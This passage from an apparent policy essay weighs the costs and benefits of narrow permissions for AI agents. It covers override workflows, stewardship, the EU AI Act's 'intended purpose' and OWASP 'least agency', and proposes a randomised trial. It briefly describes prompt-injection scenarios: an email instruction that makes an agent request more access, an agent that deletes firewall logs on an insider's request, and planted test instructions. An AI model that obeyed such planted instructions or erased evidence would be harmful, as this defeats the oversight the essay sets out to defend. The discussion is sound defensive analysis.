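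| Blocked work and running cost | $500 | $2,450 | $2,450 |
| Net benefit | +$3,100 | −$2,282 | +$14,350 |

The customer-service agent does much the same job all day, so a limit rarely gets in its way. The research assistant's work is harder to predict, so its limits block 15% of legitimate tasks, and the people who depend on it have more reason to work around them. The values of *r* and *B* are both plausible. Alhindi's tool limits stopped 73% of scripted attacks, and in another test at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that an automatically written plan had left out.

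One research assistant can carry both kinds of risk. If the same limits reduce both, the deployer gets both benefits but pays the costs only once, so the net benefit is $168 + $16,800 − $2,450 = $14,518. Almost all of that depends on an event that happens once in two million tasks.

### What would change the answers

The customer-service result is hard to overturn. The limit would lose money if it blocked more than about 227 tasks in 1,000 instead of 20, or if harmful events were rarer than about one in 14,400 tasks. The gain would also disappear if each blocked task cost $170, perhaps because frustrated customers cancelled their orders.

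If ordinary accidents were the only concern, the research assistant's limits would lose money even if they blocked no tasks, because they prevent $168 of harm and cost $200 to run. With the cost of blocked tasks included, accidents would have to be about 15 times as common for the limits to break even.

One of the limits might still be worthwhile on its own. Suppose a ban on sending files outside the company accounts for $160 of the $168, blocks two tasks worth $30 in total, and costs $50 to run. The ban gains $160 − $30 − $50, or $80, so the deployer should keep it and drop the other limits. The deployer would miss this if it assessed the limits only as a package.

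The disaster case depends on how often disasters happen, which nobody can measure well. The limits are worthwhile as long as a disaster happens more often than about once in 13.7 million tasks. To be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, a deployer would need about 41 million tasks without a disaster, because the upper bound on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of disaster-free tasks.

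The values of *w* and *d* are also doubtful here, because someone planning a catastrophe will try harder than a busy researcher to get around a limit or find another supplier. If both were 0.8, the result would fall to −$850.

At these figures, the limits cost about $14.6 million in blocked work and administration for each $100 million disaster they prevent, which is worthwhile for society. But a deployer that would bear only a tenth of the loss from a disaster would lose a net $770 per 1,000 tasks by adopting the limits, and might reasonably prefer the broad configuration. Doctors face the same conflict over antibiotic resistance. Decisions about rare disasters therefore shouldn't be left to each deployer's own cost-benefit calculation. The developer or a regulator is better placed to make them.

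### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every blocked task the same cost, but a few may be far more expensive than the rest. If one of the customer-service agent's 20 blocked tasks cost $3,200 and the others $15 each, the limit would lose $85 per 1,000 tasks. MERINO is a medical example, since a drug that suits most patients can still fail the few who need a broader one. A deployer should look for such cases before relying on an average.

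Displacement can also make a limit cause net harm. An employee who moves confidential work to a personal account may create a bigger risk than the one the company removed, because nobody logs what happens there. In that case *d* is greater than 1. So *d* should measure the harm that moves elsewhere, not the number of people who switch.

People also change what they ask for. In INSPIRE, most of the improvement came from doctors who chose a narrower drug before any prompt appeared. Employees may similarly stop asking an assistant for things it has refused, including things they were entitled to, and a count of blocked tasks would not include the requests they never made.

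Finally, the inputs change over time. A new model may be harder to mislead, which lowers *H*, or better at finding gaps in the software, which lowers *r*. It therefore makes sense to try a low and a high value for each input and see whether the sign of the answer changes. If it does, the deployer knows which input to measure first.

### A programme built on the hospital lessons

How many tasks are blocked and how much evasion occurs depend partly on how well the deployer runs the limits. The furniture retailer could start by listing the access that several months of delivery jobs used, and give the agent only that. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, likewise recommends deploying agents in phases. An organisation should widen an agent's access as it learns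 how the agent behaves, and narrow it again after failures.

The next requirement is a quick override. Suppose a customer has two orders and wants them delivered together, but the agent can read only one. The agent stops, and the software shows an employee which record the agent needs. The employee picks a reason and approves access. The work continues within seconds, and the retailer has a note of what happened.

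Not every request should be this easy:

| Request | Who decides | How long the permission lasts | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a second order from the same customer | The employee on the case | Until the case closes | A random sample |
| Refund £60 when the cap is £50 | A colleague on shift | One refund | A random sample, plus the daily total |
| Send customer records outside the company | The steward, after checking the recipient | One message | Every case |
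| Discuss a dangerous subject in detail | The developer, through verified access | Until the developer next checks the user | The developer's monitoring |

The agent should not influence who approves a request. Under the agencies' guidance, organisations should prevent agents from changing their own privileges and have designers or operators decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in an email could lead the agent to request more access and write the justification for it. The approval screen should therefore show the exact action and the record it affects, taken from the software rather than the agent's description.

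The hospital evidence suggests that somebody must be available to make decisions at night, or people will wait until the rule lapses. If a request is urgent and the action is easy to reverse, the employee can go ahead and the steward can review it the next morning, much as some hospitals allow one dose of a restricted drug before approval. This approach doesn't suit paying strangers or deleting records, which are hard to reverse. The evidence also suggests that employees should choose from a short list of reasons, and that the software should check the chosen reason against the facts it already holds. If an employee selects "two orders, one delivery", the software can confirm that the second order exists.

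Overrides also have to be rare enough that people read them, given how quickly testers stopped refusing dangerous commands after dozens of requests.

Each exception should expire automatically. The agencies recommend credentials that stop working when the job is complete and, for actions with serious consequences, "just-in-time" credentials, which the system issues only when needed. A permission that people keep requesting probably belongs in the default. If leaving it out blocks 12 legitimate tasks in 1,000, at $15 each, the omission costs $180 per 1,000 tasks. The retailer should include the permission if it would add less than that in expected harm.

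Reviewers should read every high-stakes exception and a random sample of everything else, including tasks that seemed to go well. If they find no problems in a random sample of 300 tasks, they can be 95% confident that problems affect fewer than about 1% of tasks. The agencies also tell organisations to prioritise cases in which a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action. For each of these, reviewers should record whether the limit prevented harm or obstructed legitimate work.

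The retailer can estimate *B* from this record. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks in a month and the software blocks 180 of them. If reviewers read a random 60 of the blocked tasks and find that 54 were legitimate, the retailer can estimate that the software blocked 162 legitimate tasks, or about 16 per 1,000 tasks. The retailer should also occasionally ask employees what they have given up trying to do.

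Teams need to see the results, so the retailer could send the delivery team a monthly note showing how many exceptions it requested, how many it used, how much legitimate work the limits blocked and what went wrong. Like the INSPIRE prompt, the note should give absolute rates, such as "three in 1,000 delivery jobs needed access to a second order". The retailer should calculate those rates from all the team's tasks, without grouping them by the reasons employees enter, so that nobody can improve a score by relabelling a request. It should also count mistaken vouchers alongside mistaken refunds, in case one has replaced the other.

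### Who acts as steward

Usually a physician leads a hospital programme and a pharmacist handles most of the daily work. In a large company, the nearest equivalents are a senior manager from the business and an engineer from the team that controls staff accounts and permissions. The engineer knows what access a tool gives, and the manager knows which refusals will disrupt people's work. If they disagree, one named person has to decide. In their guidance, the agencies also call for policies that settle who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, because it can be hard to tell which agent in a chain caused an error.

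A small retailer can't afford a team, but its operations manager could spend an hour a week on the exceptions and rely on the software supplier for sensible defaults. Those defaults matter a lot because many small customers will never change them.

The steward should be accountable for the work they block as well as for incidents, because a steward judged only on reducing incidents will refuse too much. A steward who reports to the head of sales may refuse almost nothing. The developer has to be the main steward for dangerous subjects, since a deployer sees only its own users and may not recognise a question that would help someone make a weapon.

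### Intended purpose in EU law

European law already gives companies a reason to write down what an AI system is for. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The retailer could therefore be the provider of its delivery assistant even though another company trained the model inside it.

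The purpose matters because the strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. An assistant that only rearranges deliveries would probably not count as high-risk.

It is harder to say what a general-purpose assistant is for. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept of intended purpose "sits oddly" with such systems, and that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their obligations.

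Draft guidance would make that tactic less useful. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything, without consistently limiting its use, counts as intended for high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service doesn't change this if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But if the final version keeps this rule, a provider will have to either meet the high-risk duties or describe a narrower product in all its materials.

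A company can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. If the retailer's personnel department began using a general assistant to rank job applicants, the retailer might become responsible for a high-risk system that nobody had designed as one. Narrow permissions would help prevent this kind of gradual change by keeping the assistant from opening job applications.

The law still requires less than a narrow configuration in one respect, because intended purpose depends mainly on what the provider writes. A company could honestly describe its assistant as a delivery tool and still give it access to the whole customer database.

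The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

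The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which explain how to comply. Companies that follow them are presumed to have complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies must already support their staff's understanding of AI, and the monthly feedback to teams could be part of that.

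### Security guidance on minimal agency

Security guidance comes closer to requiring narrow configurations, although it is not legally binding. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its risk list, which for the first time weighed expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said that "excessive agency", OWASP's term for needless tools, permissions or autonomy, had risen to third place. It was sixth in the 2025 edition.

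OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of its ten risks to real incidents, including the Replit deletion. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle behind the list as "least agency", or giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

Least agency goes further than least privilege by also limiting what an agent does on its own. Two delivery agents might both have permission to refund £50, but one issues the refund itself and the other prepares it for an employee to approve. The second has nearly the same privileges but less agency. If approval takes an employee a minute, the customer-service case suggests that it makes little sense for a £5 refund but a great deal of sense for a change to a supplier's bank details.

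Official advice differs on how far to take this. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides for a January talk, lists strict limits on tools, sealed environments and approval for each action among the main precautions. Requiring approval for every action would probably fail, because people soon stop reading the requests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners more realistically recommend approval only for actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as deleting important records.

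In other ways the agencies are stricter. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They illustrate the risk with an imagined case in which a company lets an agent that installs software updates write to any file. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. An agent that could write only to the folders it updates would have left the evidence in the logs intact.

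That example supports narrow permissions, but it doesn't justify keeping agents away from all sensitive work. Discharge summaries are sensitive, but an agent that can open only one patient's record may still be worth using. The agencies advise putting containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature. This is a reasonable starting point for power stations and defence systems, which their guidance also addresses. For a furniture shop, it could mean giving up a lot of useful work to avoid small losses. Incident lists can't show how much useful work is lost, because nobody reports the tasks an agent would have finished safely.

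### A trial that randomises teams

A company could measure the benefits and drawbacks of a narrow default with a trial modelled on INSPIRE. The company would randomise teams instead of individual employees, because colleagues share habits, accounts and tips for getting round restrictions. Teams that share a manager or an agent would count as one unit. The company would pair teams that do similar work and have had similar numbers of incidents, then randomly choose one team in each pair to receive the narrow default, with its overrides and feedback. The other team would keep its present configuration.

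The company would collect baseline records for six months, then run the trial for a year. Both groups would use the same underlying model and receive any update on the same day. Otherwise, the effect of a better model could be mistaken for the effect of the narrow configuration. Both groups would also need identical logging, because if only the narrow teams kept detailed records, the company would find more of their mistakes and might conclude that the limits had caused them.

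There should be two main outcomes:

- The loss from harmful events per 1,000 tasks, whichever tool caused them. Reviewers would judge each event without knowing which group it came from.
- The share of legitimate tasks that the team finished on time, by any method. The company would decide in advance how large a fall it could accept, such as two percentage points.

The analysis should include every task that reached the team, even if the employee overrode the limit or did the work with an unapproved tool. It should classify tasks by what the customer asked for, not by the reason the employee gave. The company would then compare how much each group changed from its own baseline, as INSPIRE did. Network records and an anonymous survey could show whether teams with the narrow default had started using more outside AI.

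The number of teams needed depends mostly on how common the harm is. A standard formula for trials with paired groups is:

pairs = 2 + 7.84 × [(*h*₀ + *h*₁)/*n* + *k*²(*h*₀² + *h*₁²)] / (*h*₀ − *h*₁)²

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the rates of harmful events per task in the broad and narrow teams, *n* is the number of tasks per team, and *k* is how much the true rates vary between similar teams, as a share of the average. The factor of 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

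In the customer-service case, *h*₀ is 0.0005. The limits remove 72% of the harm (0.8 × 0.9), so *h*₁ is 0.00014. If each team handles 2,000 tasks and *k* is 0.5, the trial needs 26 pairs. Starting with 30 pairs would allow for teams that drop out, and the company would expect about 30 harmful events in the broad teams and eight in the narrow ones. A large retailer or call-centre company could run a trial of this size.

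The research assistant's ordinary accidents are ten times rarer, and the limits prevent only about a third of them, so the same calculation gives roughly 1,180 pairs. Few companies have that many research teams, though a supplier might reach that number by randomising its customers. No feasible trial would be large enough to test whether the limits prevent a disaster that happens once in two million tasks.

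A smaller trial could still measure how much the limits hinder the research teams, since blocked tasks are common. To get some evidence of how well the limits protect against attacks, the company could plant harmless test instructions in documents the assistant reads, such as one telling it to send an empty file to a test address, and count how often each group's assistant obeys. This would estimate *r* for that kind of attack, although a real attacker might use a method the testers hadn't thought of.

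The trial could also help show whether requiring someone's permission works better than a default people can override, a question the hospital studies left open. Half of the narrow teams, again chosen at random, could approve their own exceptions, and the other half would need a colleague's agreement. Fifteen teams in each half would probably be too few to compare serious harm. But at 20 blocked tasks per 1,000, each half would have about 600 blocked tasks, which should be enough to detect a large difference in how long people waited, how often they gave up, and how many turned to another tool.
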